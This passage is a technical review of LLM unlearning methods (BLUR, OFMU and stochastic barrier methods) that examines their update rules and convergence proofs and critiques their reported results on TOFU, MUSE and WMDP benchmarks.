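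NGDiff doesn't meet the objection, since it treats the two goals as equals. A constraint does. In PDU's problem no amount of extra forgetting can justify a retain loss above $\varepsilon$, so retention has absolute priority up to the budget. For a developer who wants forgetting to come first, the same construction works the other way round:

$$\min_\theta\; r(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(\theta)\le\delta,$$

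where $\delta$ is the highest forget loss the developer will accept.

Reisizadeh and colleagues come close to this themselves when they derive their method. They rewrite the bilevel problem as minimising $r$ subject to $f(\theta) = f^\star$, where $f^\star$ is the lowest possible forget loss. Solving the lower-level problem then provides $f^\star$. For NPO and SimNPO, $f^\star$ is known in advance to be zero, so a developer can set $\delta$ just above zero without solving the lower-level problem.

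The small tolerance is important because it means multiplier updates can reach a suitable finite weight. In the earlier toy problem with the smooth lower loss, no finite weight reaches the exact solution, $\theta=1$, so without a tolerance the updates would keep increasing the weight forever. Allowing a lower loss of 0.01 gives $\theta = 1.1$, which a weight of 9 produces exactly.

They are less certain to find the right multiplier in a real model. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues report that PDU's multiplier cycles repeatedly, and they blame the symmetric update, which loosens the protection of retention as quickly as it tightens it. Their method keeps the retain budget and the multiplier, but lets the multiplier fall much more slowly than it rises. It also keeps an inner loop, so they evidently do not think a constraint alone is enough.

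## The case for forgetting first: the BLUR method

A retain budget limits how much damage forgetting may do. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead want forgetting to take priority. Their method, BLUR (Bi-Level UnleaRning), puts the forget loss on the lower level and the retain loss on the upper one. They presented it at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026. Six of the nine authors had earlier worked on NGDiff, which gives forgetting and retention equal priority.

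### Why forgetting should come first

Developers usually turn to unlearning because a privacy law requires it or because the model has learned something harmful. Reisizadeh and colleagues argue that in these cases incomplete removal is a failure, however capable the model remains. Retention also matters, but it is limited to the capacity left after forgetting. The bilevel problem expresses this priority, which a weighted sum of the two objectives can't do.

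Taken literally, the argument for putting forgetting first would also justify deleting the whole model. Developers use unlearning because they also want to keep a useful model, so at some level of damage they would rather retrain it or withdraw it.

A model can also forget completely without reaching the lowest possible forget loss. The retrained model was trained without the forget set, so a deletion request has nothing left to remove from it, yet its NPO loss is far from the minimum. Suppose it gives a forgotten answer a probability a thousand times lower than the original model did. With $\beta = 0.1$, its NPO loss on that answer is 8.1, compared with 13.9 before unlearning and a lower limit of zero. The retrained model is therefore not a solution to the bilevel problem, which requires over-forgetting. A threshold, $f(\theta)\le\delta$, fits a legal duty better than a minimum does.

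Reisizadeh and colleagues reject the opposite order of levels on conceptual and numerical grounds, but don't report the numbers. In the 2025 preprint, they limited this conclusion to the datasets they had tested. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues later chose the rejected order because they thought it made the optimisation problem easier.

### Evidence that the two gradients conflict

To show that a weighted sum handles priority badly, Reisizadeh and colleagues ran NPO with $\lambda=1$ on MUSE News with Llama 2 7B. The cosine similarity between the forget and retain gradients was mostly negative over about 1,000 training steps, so a step that helped one goal tended to harm the other. They saw the same pattern with $\lambda$ at 0.5, 1.5 and 2, and when they replaced NPO with GradDiff.

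They also measured how far each combined step served each goal. Write $\langle a,b\rangle$ for the dot product and $\hat u = \nabla f+\lambda\nabla r$ for the weighted sum's direction. The alignment with forgetting is

$$A_f = \frac{\langle \nabla f,\hat u\rangle}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2} = 1+\lambda\,\frac{\langle\nabla f,\nabla r\rangle}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2}.$$

A small step lowers the forget loss if $A_f$ is positive and raises it if $A_f$ is negative. The alignment with retention, $A_r$, has the same form with $\nabla r$ in place of $\nabla f$ outside $\hat u$. During NPO training, the balance between the two kept switching, and changing $\lambda$ did not stop this.

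The measurements support the narrow claim that, with a fixed weight, nothing ensures that the forget loss falls at every step. They are weaker evidence that the weighted sum works badly, because a successful run would also produce strong conflict late in training. At any minimum of the weighted sum, $\nabla f = -\lambda\nabla r$, so unless both gradients are zero, they point in exactly opposite directions and their cosine similarity is −1. Near such a point, noise from small batches could easily make the alignments flip. Conflict in the first few steps would be more informative about the task itself.

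NPO's gradient shrinks as the model forgets, but the retain gradient may not. As $\lVert\nabla f\rVert$ shrinks, $A_f$ becomes more sensitive to conflict, so the combined update can start to undo forgetting just when the model has made progress. BLUR should prevent this reversal.

### The update direction

BLUR needs a direction $u$ that always lowers the forget loss, at a rate the developer sets through a constant $\gamma>0$:

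$$\langle\nabla f,u\rangle=\gamma\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2.$$

Among all the directions that satisfy this, it should help retention as much as possible. BLUR starts from the retain gradient and subtracts its projection onto the forget gradient, which leaves only the part at right angles to $\nabla f$. To first order, moving along that part doesn't affect the forget loss. BLUR then adds $\gamma$ times the forget gradient:

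$$u=\gamma\nabla f+\nabla r-\frac{\langle\nabla f,\nabla r\rangle}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2}\nabla f.$$

Taking the dot product with $\nabla f$ confirms the requirement:

$$\langle\nabla f,u\rangle=\gamma\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2+\langle\nabla f,\nabla r\rangle-\frac{\langle\nabla f,\nabla r\rangle}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2}\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2=\gamma\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2.$$

The last two terms cancel whatever the retain gradient is. The model's weights then change by $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta u$, with step size $\eta$.

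Take a model with two weights, $\nabla f=(1,0)$ and $\nabla r=(-2,1)$. The projection of $\nabla r$ onto $\nabla f$ is $(-2,0)$, so the part that BLUR keeps is $(0,1)$. To first order, one small step has these effects:

| Update | Direction | Change in forget loss | Change in retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | $(-1,1)$ | $+\eta$ | $-3\eta$ |
| BLUR, $\gamma=1$ | $(1,1)$ | $-\eta$ | $+\eta$ |
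| BLUR, $\gamma=0.25$ | $(0.25,1)$ | $-0.25\eta$ | $-0.5\eta$ |

The equal-weight sum improves retention but makes forgetting worse, while BLUR with $\gamma=1$ improves forgetting but makes retention worse. With $\gamma=0.25$ both losses fall, though the forget loss falls only a quarter as fast as with $\gamma=1$. In this example the retain loss changes by $-(1-2\gamma)\eta$, so any $\gamma$ below 0.5 reduces both losses.

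In general, the retain loss falls whenever $\lVert\nabla r_\perp\rVert^2+\gamma\langle\nabla f,\nabla r\rangle$ is positive, where $\nabla r_\perp$ is the part of the retain gradient at right angles to the forget gradient. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, $\nabla r_\perp$ is zero and no positive $\gamma$ can protect retention. Someone therefore still has to choose $\gamma$ to balance forgetting against retention, but a bad choice can't reverse the forgetting, as a bad choice of $\lambda$ can.

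Collecting terms gives $u=\xi\nabla f+\nabla r$ with

$$\xi=\gamma-\frac{\langle\nabla f,\nabla r\rangle}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2}.$$

BLUR is thus another weighted sum whose weight adapts at every step. It has no inner loop and, like ordinary weighted-sum training, needs two gradients per update. Reisizadeh and colleagues say it uses no extra memory. That is doubtful, because a program has to store the two gradients separately until it has calculated $\xi$, whereas with a fixed weighted sum it can add them up in one place. For a model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each, the second gradient takes 14 GB.

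The projection reverses the roles of the two gradients in GU, which removes from the forget gradient whatever would harm retention. It also resembles an earlier general-purpose algorithm from *BOME! Bilevel Optimization Made Easy* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2022). BLUR takes the direction closest to the upper-level gradient that lowers the lower-level loss at exactly the required rate, while BOME also allows directions that lower it faster.

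The two rules give the same direction when the gradients conflict, but different directions when the gradients agree. If the retain gradient in the example is changed to $(2,1)$ and $\gamma$ stays at 1, the rule of Ye and colleagues leaves that gradient unchanged, which lowers the forget loss by $2\eta$ and the retain loss by $5\eta$. BLUR cuts it back to $(1,1)$ because its requirement is exact, and this lowers the two losses by only $\eta$ and $3\eta$.

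The guarantee also assumes plain gradient descent on exact gradients. An optimiser such as Adam rescales each weight's step separately, so the resulting step may no longer have a positive dot product with the forget gradient.

### The convergence theorem

Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that BLUR's gradients become small on average. They assume that $f$ and $r$ are continuously differentiable, and that neither gradient changes too abruptly (it is Lipschitz: $\lVert\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(y)\rVert\le L_f\lVert x-y\rVert$, and likewise for $r$ with a constant $L_r$). They also assume that a single constant $C$ bounds both losses and both gradients. They don't assume convexity. After $T$ steps of size $\eta$,

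$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\lVert\nabla f(\theta_t)\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2C}{T\eta\gamma}+\frac{L_f\,\eta\, C_1^2}{2\gamma},\qquad C_1=(2+\gamma)C.$$

The proof first shows that each update lowers the forget loss $f$ by at least $\eta\gamma\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$, minus an error of at most $\tfrac12L_f\eta^2C_1^2$ from the curvature of the loss. Since $f$ lies between $-C$ and $C$, it can't fall by more than $2C$ in total. Summing over the steps and dividing by $T\eta\gamma$ gives the bound.

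The first term shrinks with longer training, but the second depends only on the step size. To shrink both, the step size has to fall in proportion to $T^{-1/2}$ as the planned number of steps $T$ grows. The average squared forget gradient then falls at the same rate. A similar argument for the retain loss shows that the average of $\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2+\lVert u\rVert^2$ falls in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$, so halving that bound can take sixteen times as many steps. The retain argument also needs $\eta\le 1/L_r$, which the theorem doesn't state but which holds once $T$ is large enough.

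The assumptions are ordinary for this kind of proof, but they don't fit every loss in use. The gradient ascent loss has no lower bound, and the usual retain loss, $-\log\pi_\theta$, has no upper bound, so the theorem can cover them only if training stays within a region where both remain moderate. The experiments also use a constant learning rate, so the second term remains. Once the forget gradient is small enough, the curvature error can outweigh the guaranteed improvement, and the forget loss may rise again.

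Reisizadeh and colleagues then conclude that $\nabla f$ and $u$ converge to zero, but this doesn't follow. A small average only ensures that the gradients are small at some step of the run. The step size also depends on $T$, so a longer run takes different steps from the start instead of continuing a shorter one.

### What small gradients leave open

The theorem is about the forget *gradient*, which can be small even when the forget loss is not. NPO's gradient with respect to the score of the answer to be forgotten contains the factor $1-\pi_\theta$, which is almost zero if the model recites that answer with near certainty. A model that has memorised the forget set perfectly therefore nearly meets the condition before unlearning begins. Gradient descent normally moves away from such a point, but meeting the condition does not show whether the model has forgotten the set or memorised it perfectly.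 Ye and colleagues argue against replacing a lower-level problem with a zero-gradient condition partly because a zero gradient in a neural network may mark a maximum or a saddle point.

The NPO loss can approach zero, but no model attains it, so the gradient can shrink while the logits diverge. However small the gradient becomes, the lower-level problem still has no solutions over which to minimise the retain loss.

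A further difficulty concerns the test for an optimal solution. Reisizadeh and colleagues ask for a point where

$$\nabla f(\theta)=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\nabla r(\theta)+\zeta\,\nabla f(\theta)=0$$

for some finite multiplier $\zeta$. If the first equation holds, the second reduces to $\nabla r(\theta)=0$. So the model would have to be stationary for retention as well, as if forgetting imposed no cost at all. Ye and colleagues explained in 2022 why this usual multiplier condition fails for bilevel problems, except in the rare case where both gradients vanish. Under suitable regularity assumptions, the correct condition for a simple bilevel problem is

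$$\nabla r(\theta)+\nabla^2 f(\theta)\,\omega=0,$$

where $\nabla^2 f$ is the matrix of second derivatives and $\omega$ is a vector of multipliers. At a solution, the retain gradient may still point in directions in which the forget loss curves upwards, but it can't point in a direction in which the forget loss is flat to second order. BLUR never computes second derivatives and doesn't check this.

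In the conference version, Reisizadeh and colleagues replace the two zeros with small tolerances. This removes the contradiction, since a tiny but nonzero $\nabla f$ can balance a large $\nabla r$ if the multiplier $\zeta$ is large enough. However, $\zeta$ must grow without limit as the tolerances shrink.

### The toy example again

Their toy example illustrates the same point, but its form favours the weighted sum. The upper loss is $(\theta-2)^2$, and the lower loss has sharp corners at −1 and 1, so any weight of at least 1 on the lower loss gives the bilevel solution, $\theta=1$.

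*Penalty-based Methods for Simple Bilevel Optimization under Hölderian Error Bounds* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for convex losses, a finite weight gives exactly the bilevel solutions if the lower loss rises at least in proportion to the distance from its set of minima. In the toy example, the paper's formula guarantees this for any weight above 3, though a weight of 1 is enough.

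When the lower loss is smooth, defined as the squared distance from $\theta$ to the interval $[-1,1]$, the minimiser of the weighted sum only approaches $\theta=1$ as the weight grows. Chen and colleagues guarantee an approximate solution in this case, and the weight their bound requires is inversely proportional to the permitted error. The smooth loss would have made a better argument for BLUR. It is also the only one of the two that the convergence theorem covers, because the original loss has corners.

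BLUR handles the smooth version well from some starting points. Suppose $\theta=1+\delta$, slightly above the solution. A fixed weighted sum would stop there if its weight on forgetting were $1/\delta-1$. BLUR's coefficient there is $\xi=\gamma+1/\delta-1$, which is always larger by $\gamma$, so BLUR keeps moving towards 1. In effect, it raises the weight on forgetting as fast as needed, so nobody has to choose a final value.

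BLUR fails when it starts from the other side, at $\theta=-3$. With only one weight, the retain gradient has no component orthogonal to the forget gradient, so $u=\gamma\nabla f$ and the update leaves out the retain gradient. BLUR approaches −1, the nearest point with zero forget loss, and stalls. The retain loss at −1 is 9, compared with 1 at the true solution. Both $\nabla f$ and $u$ go to zero, so the run meets the theorem's conditions but still ends at the allowed point with the highest retain loss. The rule of Ye and colleagues follows the retain gradient through the interval and settles at 1.

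Adding a second weight that affects only retention doesn't help, because BLUR would set that weight correctly and still leave the first one at −1. How much this matters in an LLM depends on how often the two gradients agree, and the measurements on MUSE News suggest they seldom do.

### Results on TOFU and MUSE

For TOFU, Reisizadeh and colleagues used the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and combined BLUR with the NPO loss. In each cell, the first number is for forgetting 5% of the authors and the second for 10%.

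| Method | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.60 / 0.59 |
| GradDiff | ≈0 / ≈0 | 0.52 / 0.49 |
| NPO | 0.40 / 0.08 | 0.47 / 0.51 |
| SimNPO | 0.07 / 0.005 | 0.57 / 0.58 |
| BLUR–NPO | 0.80 / 0.91 | 0.52 / 0.55 |

BLUR improves on NPO in every column. NPO also passes the usual threshold of 0.05 on both tasks, though only narrowly on the larger one. SimNPO keeps more utility but fails the 10% test. Its result is hard to interpret because the paper's text lists a retain weight of 2.5 and a margin of 0.125, while the table lists 0.15 and 2.0.

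The MUSE experiments used Llama 2 7B. The first three columns of the table below show results for News. The last shows retained knowledge on Books, where every unlearning method in the table scored zero on both memory measures for the forget set.

| Method | Verbatim memory, forget set | Knowledge, forget set | Knowledge, retain set | Books: knowledge, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | 66.9 |
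| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 74.5 |
| GradDiff | 4.9 | 31.3 | 22.9 | 14.4 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 43.9 | 37.5 | 31.8 |
| SimNPO | 6.7 | 46.2 | 35.9 | 49.3 |
| NGDiff | 0.0 | 35.7 | 41.8 | 44.1 |
| BLUR–NPO | 0.0 | 29.0 | 46.7 | 52.7 |

BLUR keeps more knowledge than any other unlearning method in the table, on both datasets. On News, its verbatim memory drops to zero early and its retained knowledge then rises over the remaining passes through the data, which is broadly consistent with the forgetting-first argument. In one example from Reisizadeh and colleagues, the models are asked who defended a plan for rape trials without juries in Scotland. The NPO, SimNPO and NGDiff models still name First Minister Humza Yousaf. The BLUR model answers "100% of lawyers surveyed", which is wrong but doesn't reveal the name.

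Lower scores on the forget set are better only if the aim is to forget as much as possible. BLUR forgets the wording of the articles completely, which is more than it would need to forget to match the retrained model. Its PrivLeak score of +109.5 is as far from zero as NPO's. On knowledge of the articles, GradDiff and NGDiff both score closer than BLUR to the retrained model's 33.1.

The comparison also gave BLUR more tuning. Reisizadeh and colleagues searched over five values of $\gamma$, five of $\beta$ and two learning rates on News, and took the other methods' settings from earlier papers. The results jump around from one setting to the next. At the chosen learning rate and $\beta=0.05$:

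| $\gamma$ | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 (reported) | 1.1 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, forget set | 32.9 | 34.2 | 29.0 | 46.7 | 22.1 |
| Knowledge, retain set | 27.1 | 30.3 | 46.7 | 43.6 | 40.1 |

Raising $\gamma$ from 1.0 to 1.1 puts more weight on forgetting, yet the score on the forget set rises from 29.0 to 46.7. Such erratic differences look more like noise between runs than an effect of $\gamma$, and the paper gives only one number for each setting. The reported run retains the most knowledge of any in the search. If we leave out the settings where $\beta$ approaches zero and the model collapses, the other 20 runs at this learning rate average 38.2 on the forget set and 40.7 on the retain set. These averages are better than NPO's on both sets but slightly worse than NGDiff's, and only three of the 20 runs beat NGDiff on both.

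The same search contains a fairer comparison with NPO. At NPO's own learning rate and $\beta=0.1$, BLUR scores between 37.9 and 41.8 on the forget set, where lower is better, and between 40.5 and 44.4 on the retain set, depending on $\gamma$. NPO scores 43.9 and 37.5. BLUR's gain of a few points on each measure is much smaller than the headline result, but it appears in all five runs.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also tried a relearning attack on News, fine-tuning the unlearned models on 600 samples from the forget set. Verbatim memory rose from zero to 48.4 for BLUR and to 56.6 for NPO, against 58.4 in the original model. Knowledge of the articles rose to 50.3 and 57.6. BLUR does better than NPO, but it still regains about four fifths of the original's verbatim memory, which is a poor result for a method based on the premise that incomplete removal is unacceptable. Some of that memory may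 be newly learned, since the attack trains on the forget set itself, and the researchers did not attack a retrained model to find out how much.

### BLUR with the RMU losses on WMDP

The WMDP test uses Zephyr-7B. For this test, Reisizadeh and colleagues also tried BLUR and NGDiff with the forget and retain losses from RMU. Each number is an accuracy in per cent, and random guessing scores about 25.

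| Method | MMLU | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.1 | 63.7 | 44.0 |
| NPO | 40.0 | 42.5 | 28.3 |
| SimNPO | 47.1 | 41.6 | 32.2 |
| BLUR–NPO | 48.4 | 27.6 | 26.5 |
| RMU | 57.1 | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| NGDiff–RMU | 57.4 | 35.6 | 26.8 |
| BLUR–RMU | 57.0 | 26.9 | 26.6 |

General ability depends more on the choice of losses than on the choice of algorithm. All three methods that use RMU's losses stay within about one point of the original model on MMLU, while BLUR with the NPO loss drops almost ten points. BLUR–RMU has the best balance between forgetting and general ability in the table, with accuracy on the hazardous questions close to guessing.

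BLUR–RMU's settings make it unclear whether its projection causes the lower WMDP scores. It uses $\gamma=0.00125$, so the part of the retain gradient that BLUR keeps counts 800 times as much as the guaranteed push towards forgetting. Ordinary RMU gives retention a weight of 1,200. Under plain gradient descent, the size of the forgetting step is the same in both methods, because BLUR's learning rate of 0.04 times 0.00125 is $5\times10^{-5}$, which is RMU's learning rate. BLUR–RMU therefore adds a projection and puts a third less weight on retention, and the lower weight could reduce the WMDP scores by itself. Running RMU with a weight of 800 would separate the two effects, but Reisizadeh and colleagues report RMU only with 1,200.

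## Forgetting first by penalties and barriers: OFMU and stochastic methods

BLUR prioritises forgetting in the direction of every step. *OFMU*, which Asif and Amiri (2026) presented at ICLR, instead gives forgetting its own inner loop, then uses a penalty to preserve the result while an outer step repairs the model. Asif and Amiri put forgetting first for the same reason as Reisizadeh and colleagues.

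### OFMU's two loops

OFMU maximises the ordinary training loss on the forget set, as gradient ascent does. Write $L_f(\theta)$ for that loss, so that a high $L_f$ means the model has forgotten. The inner loop tries to maximise

$$\Phi(\theta)=L_f(\theta)-\beta\,s(\theta),$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity between $\nabla L_f$ and the retain gradient $\nabla r$, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. When $s$ is positive, a step that raises the loss on the forget set also raises the retain loss. Asif and Amiri say the extra term "decorrelates" the two gradients. In fact it is largest at $s=-1$, where the gradients are opposed and forgetting improves retention.

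The bilevel problem is to minimise $r$ among the maximisers of $\Phi$. Finding those maximisers before every outer step would cost far too much, so Asif and Amiri replace the requirement with a penalty:

$$F(\theta)=r(\theta)+\rho\,\lVert\nabla\Phi(\theta)\rVert^2.$$

At a maximum of $\Phi$ the gradient is zero and the penalty vanishes. The algorithm repeats three operations:

1. *Inner loop.* Take $T$ steps uphill on $\Phi$, usually five, each with new batches of forget and retain data: $\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta_{\mathrm{in}}\nabla\Phi(\theta)$.
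2. *Outer step.* From there, take one step downhill on $F$: $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_{\mathrm{out}}\bigl(\nabla r(\theta)+2\rho\,\nabla^2\Phi(\theta)\,\nabla\Phi(\theta)\bigr)$.
3. *Penalty update.* Multiply $\rho$, which starts at 0.3, by a fixed factor between 1.5 and 2.

The outer step contains the matrix of second derivatives $\nabla^2\Phi$. For a model with 7 billion weights it would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries, but the algorithm needs only its product with the vector $v=\nabla\Phi$. A method that Barak Pearlmutter published in 1994 computes this product without forming the matrix. If we hold $v$ constant, the gradient of the single number $\langle\nabla\Phi(\theta),v\rangle$ is $\nabla^2\Phi(\theta)\,v$, so one more backward pass through the network gives the exact product for the batch in use.

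Asif and Amiri conclude that the product takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient, but they don't account for the gradients inside the cosine in $\Phi$. Because of these, the gradient of $\Phi$ needs second derivatives of the losses, and the outer step needs third derivatives. Automatic differentiation can supply both, but this takes several times as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

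Their timings are hard to reconcile with this. On a 7B model, they report that an OFMU update with five inner steps takes 2.85 times as long as a gradient ascent update, and one with ten takes 4.22 times as long. Each extra inner step would then take about a quarter as long as a gradient ascent update, although it needs a gradient on the forget set, another on the retain set, and second derivatives. The growth in memory is more plausible. OFMU's peak memory is 3.1 times that of a forward pass alone, compared with 1.3 times for gradient ascent and 1.7 times for NPO.

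### What the penalty rewards

The penalty is zero wherever $\Phi$ is flat, and a function is flat at its minima as well as at its maxima. For example, if a model has one weight $\theta$, a forget-set loss of $1-\cos\theta$, which we want to maximise, and a retain loss of $(\theta-1)^2$, the penalty is $\rho\sin^2\theta$. The similarity term drops out because, with a single weight, the cosine similarity can only be 1 or −1 and so has no slope.

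| $\theta$ | Forget-set loss | Penalty | Retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (remembered) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $\pi$ (forgotten) | 2 | 0 | 4.59 |

The bilevel solution is $\theta=\pi$, which has the lowest retain loss among the maxima of the forget-set loss. But $F$ is lower at 0, and as $\rho$ grows, its minimiser approaches 0, where the model has unlearned nothing. Asif and Amiri prove that minimisers of $F$ approach points with $\nabla\Phi=0$ as $\rho$ grows without limit. This example satisfies their lemma because $\nabla\Phi=0$ at 0 too.

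The penalty looks even worse with a real language model's loss. Counting only the gradient on the answer's score, which has size $1-\pi_\theta$, the penalty is close to zero ($0.0001\rho$) when the model gives the answer it should forget a probability of 99%, and close to its maximum ($0.98\rho$) when the model gives it 1%. The penalty is therefore much larger for a model that has forgotten the answer than for one that recites it. The ordinary loss also has no maximum for the inner loop to reach. A whole network has other flat regions, but the penalty doesn't favour those where the model has forgotten.

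Asif and Amiri partly anticipate this. They accept that their guarantee covers maxima, minima and saddle points, but reply that the inner loop climbs $\Phi$, which biases the algorithm towards maxima. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because the outer step can push away from maxima, and does so more strongly as $\rho$ grows.

In the one-weight example, the outcome depends on whether $\theta$ passes $\pi/2$ before the growing penalty turns it back. Each run starts at $\theta=0.5$ with $\rho=0.3$, takes five inner steps per round, and raises $\rho$ by half after each round. With a step size of 0.1 in both loops, $\theta$ is past $\pi/2$ after four rounds, and the penalty then pushes it towards $\pi$. With a step size of 0.01, $\theta$ climbs only to about 0.66 before the penalty turns it back, and it is within 0.01 of zero by the fourteenth round.

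Asif and Amiri's own experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, also suggest this. They tried $\rho$ at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 and found that extra inner steps improved forgetting less at the highest value. They recommend a small to moderate $\rho$, but their schedule for language models starts at 0.3 and passes 1.0 by the third increase.

The convergence proof doesn't settle the matter either. For nonconvex losses, Asif and Amiri claim that the squared gradient of $F$ becomes small, apart from noise, with enough inner and outer steps. But the final bound contains an extra term, $2G_r^2$, where $G_r$ is the maximum size of the retain gradient, and more training does not shrink this term. The proof also treats $F$ as if it never rose during the inner loop, although increasing $\Phi$ can easily damage retention. Their convex case assumes that $\Phi$ is convex, but a convex function of unrestricted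 weights has no maximum unless it is constant. The derivation uses the inequality for concave functions, so they may have meant that $\Phi$ is concave.

### OFMU's results on language models

On TOFU, OFMU keeps model utility within 0.02 of the retrained model in all six tests. Each cell below gives forget quality, then model utility.

| Model, share forgotten | NPO | SimNPO | RMU | OFMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
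| Llama 2 7B, 1% | 0.40 / 0.58 | 0.001 / 0.58 | 0.41 / 0.62 | 0.44 / 0.63 |
| Llama 2 7B, 5% | 0.09 / 0.53 | ≈0 / 0.60 | ≈0 / 0.02 | 0.14 / 0.65 |
| Llama 2 7B, 10% | 0.42 / 0.54 | ≈0 / 0.60 | ≈0 / 0.03 | 0.42 / 0.61 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 1% | 0.92 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.46 | 0.17 / 0.56 | 0.91 / 0.61 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 5% | 0.14 / 0.46 | ≈0 / 0.58 | ≈0 / 0.59 | 0.15 / 0.61 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 10% | 0.02 / 0.46 | ≈0 / 0.54 | ≈0 / 0.59 | 0.41 / 0.60 |

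OFMU improves on NPO mostly in retention. Forget quality is about the same in five of the six rows, while utility is 0.04 to 0.15 higher. On the 1B model, BLUR has better forget quality and lower utility on the two larger tasks. But Reisizadeh and colleagues also got better forget quality from NPO than Asif and Amiri did, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

The baselines look weak. On the 5% task with the 1B model, SimNPO's forget quality is $5\times10^{-100}$, whereas Reisizadeh and colleagues got 0.07. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a benchmark that compares eight unlearning methods on ten metrics, ranks SimNPO first, though with reservations about the ranking procedure. Asif and Amiri used one learning rate for all their experiments but searched over four starting values of OFMU's penalty.

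Some of the printed scores also can't be right. Forget quality comes from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The 5% task has 200 questions, and with 200 values from each model the smallest p-value the exact test can give is $2/\binom{400}{200}$, about $1.94\times10^{-119}$. The next smallest is 400 times larger. For gradient ascent on the 7B model, Asif and Amiri report a mean over five runs of $1.84\times10^{-119}$, which is below the minimum, with a standard deviation of $0.07\times10^{-119}$. This hardly affects the comparison with gradient ascent, which fails either way, but it is a reason to be cautious about the reported averages and error bars.

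A separate test removes parts of OFMU on the 5% task with Llama 2 7B. The last column shows how similar the model's internal representations are to the retrained model's on examples that are hard to unlearn.

| Version | Forget quality | Model utility | Similarity to retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full OFMU | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Without the similarity term | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Without the penalty | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.69 |

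This is the only direct evidence that the penalty helps, and the effect is small. Asif and Amiri give no error bars here. In another experiment on the same task, the standard deviations for forget quality are 0.02 to 0.03, so the similarity term's contribution could easily be noise. Both reduced versions keep the inner loop, so they don't show how much the repeated forgetting steps contribute.

Here the full method has a forget quality of 0.38 and a utility of 0.54, compared with 0.14 and 0.65 for the same model and task in the main results. One explanation is that the meaning of "forget quality" changes, since the appendix defines it as the drop in accuracy or likelihood on the forget set rather than as TOFU's p-value. Under that definition, a model can score well by forgetting too much.

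The same doubt applies to harder questions, which ask for the forgotten facts in a paraphrase, through several steps of reasoning, or in another language. OFMU's forget quality on these is 0.44, 0.38 and 0.37, and NPO's is 0.41, 0.34 and 0.33. OFMU scores higher on all three, but only by one or two standard deviations. Gradient ascent scores 0.21 on the paraphrases but practically zero on the original questions.

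Asif and Amiri report WMDP results as one minus accuracy. Converted back to accuracy, OFMU's scores are 27.2% on biology and 29.6% on cybersecurity, slightly closer to the 25% expected from guessing than RMU's 28.7% and 31.7%. On MMLU, OFMU scores 74.6% and RMU 74.2%. These MMLU scores are surprisingly high, because the model is Zephyr-7B, which scored 58.1% before any unlearning in Reisizadeh and colleagues' test. Asif and Amiri used a subset of MMLU, and an easy subset might explain the difference. They also list a retrained model that scores 82.4% on MMLU and 21.4% on biology, which is worse than guessing. It isn't clear how anyone would have produced this model, since it would mean training Zephyr from scratch without any text on the hazardous topics.

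### A barrier in place of a penalty

A barrier controls the direction of each step, so it avoids OFMU's confusion between remembering and forgetting. Ahmadi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Dynamic Barrier Perturbed Gradient Methods for Nonconvex Simple Bilevel Optimization*, build on an earlier method called dynamic barrier gradient descent, whose rule has the same form as the one Ye and colleagues use. In the notation used for BLUR, where $f$ is a forget loss to be minimised, the update direction $d$ is the one closest to the retain gradient that satisfies

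$$\langle\nabla f,d\rangle\ge\gamma\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2.$$

This inequality is the barrier. It makes every small step lower the forget loss at no less than a set rate, and the required rate falls as the forget gradient shrinks. BLUR requires equality instead. The solution is $d=\nabla r+\lambda\nabla f$ with

$$\lambda=\max\left\{\gamma-\frac{\langle\nabla f,\nabla r\rangle}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2},\;0\right\}.$$

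In the one-weight example the forget loss becomes $\cos\theta-1$. Starting from $\theta=0.5$, increasing $\theta$ at first serves both goals. Beyond $\theta=1$ the retain gradient pushes $\theta$ back down, but the barrier term outweighs it. Small steps with exact gradients therefore carry $\theta$ to $\pi$, and this doesn't depend on a schedule changing fast enough.

Real training estimates gradients from small batches, and noise in these estimates can make the formula fail. Suppose $\nabla f=(0.1,0)$, $\nabla r=(-1,1)$ and $\gamma=0.2$. Then $\lambda=10.2$ and $d=(0.02,1)$, which lowers the forget loss slightly. If a noisy batch gives $(-0.02,0)$ as the forget gradient, the two gradients no longer appear to conflict and $\lambda$ drops to zero. The step then follows the retain gradient alone, and the true forget loss rises by $0.1\eta$. Such errors become more likely as the forget gradient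 shrinks, because the noise does not shrink with it.

Ahmadi and colleagues propose three repairs:

- *SDBPG* adds a small constant $\kappa$ to the denominator, replacing $\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$ with $\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2+\kappa$. This keeps the ratio stable but weakens the barrier when the forget gradient is small. In the one-weight example, with $\gamma=0.2$ and $\kappa=10^{-4}$ as in their experiments, $\theta$ settles at 3.02 and never reaches $\pi$.
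- *PR-SDBPG* turns the barrier into a soft penalty on violations, with a weight $\mu$. The multiplier then has a fixed upper limit however small the forget gradient becomes.
- *VR-PR-SDBPG* adds variance reduction, which combines each new batch gradient with a running estimate from earlier batches.

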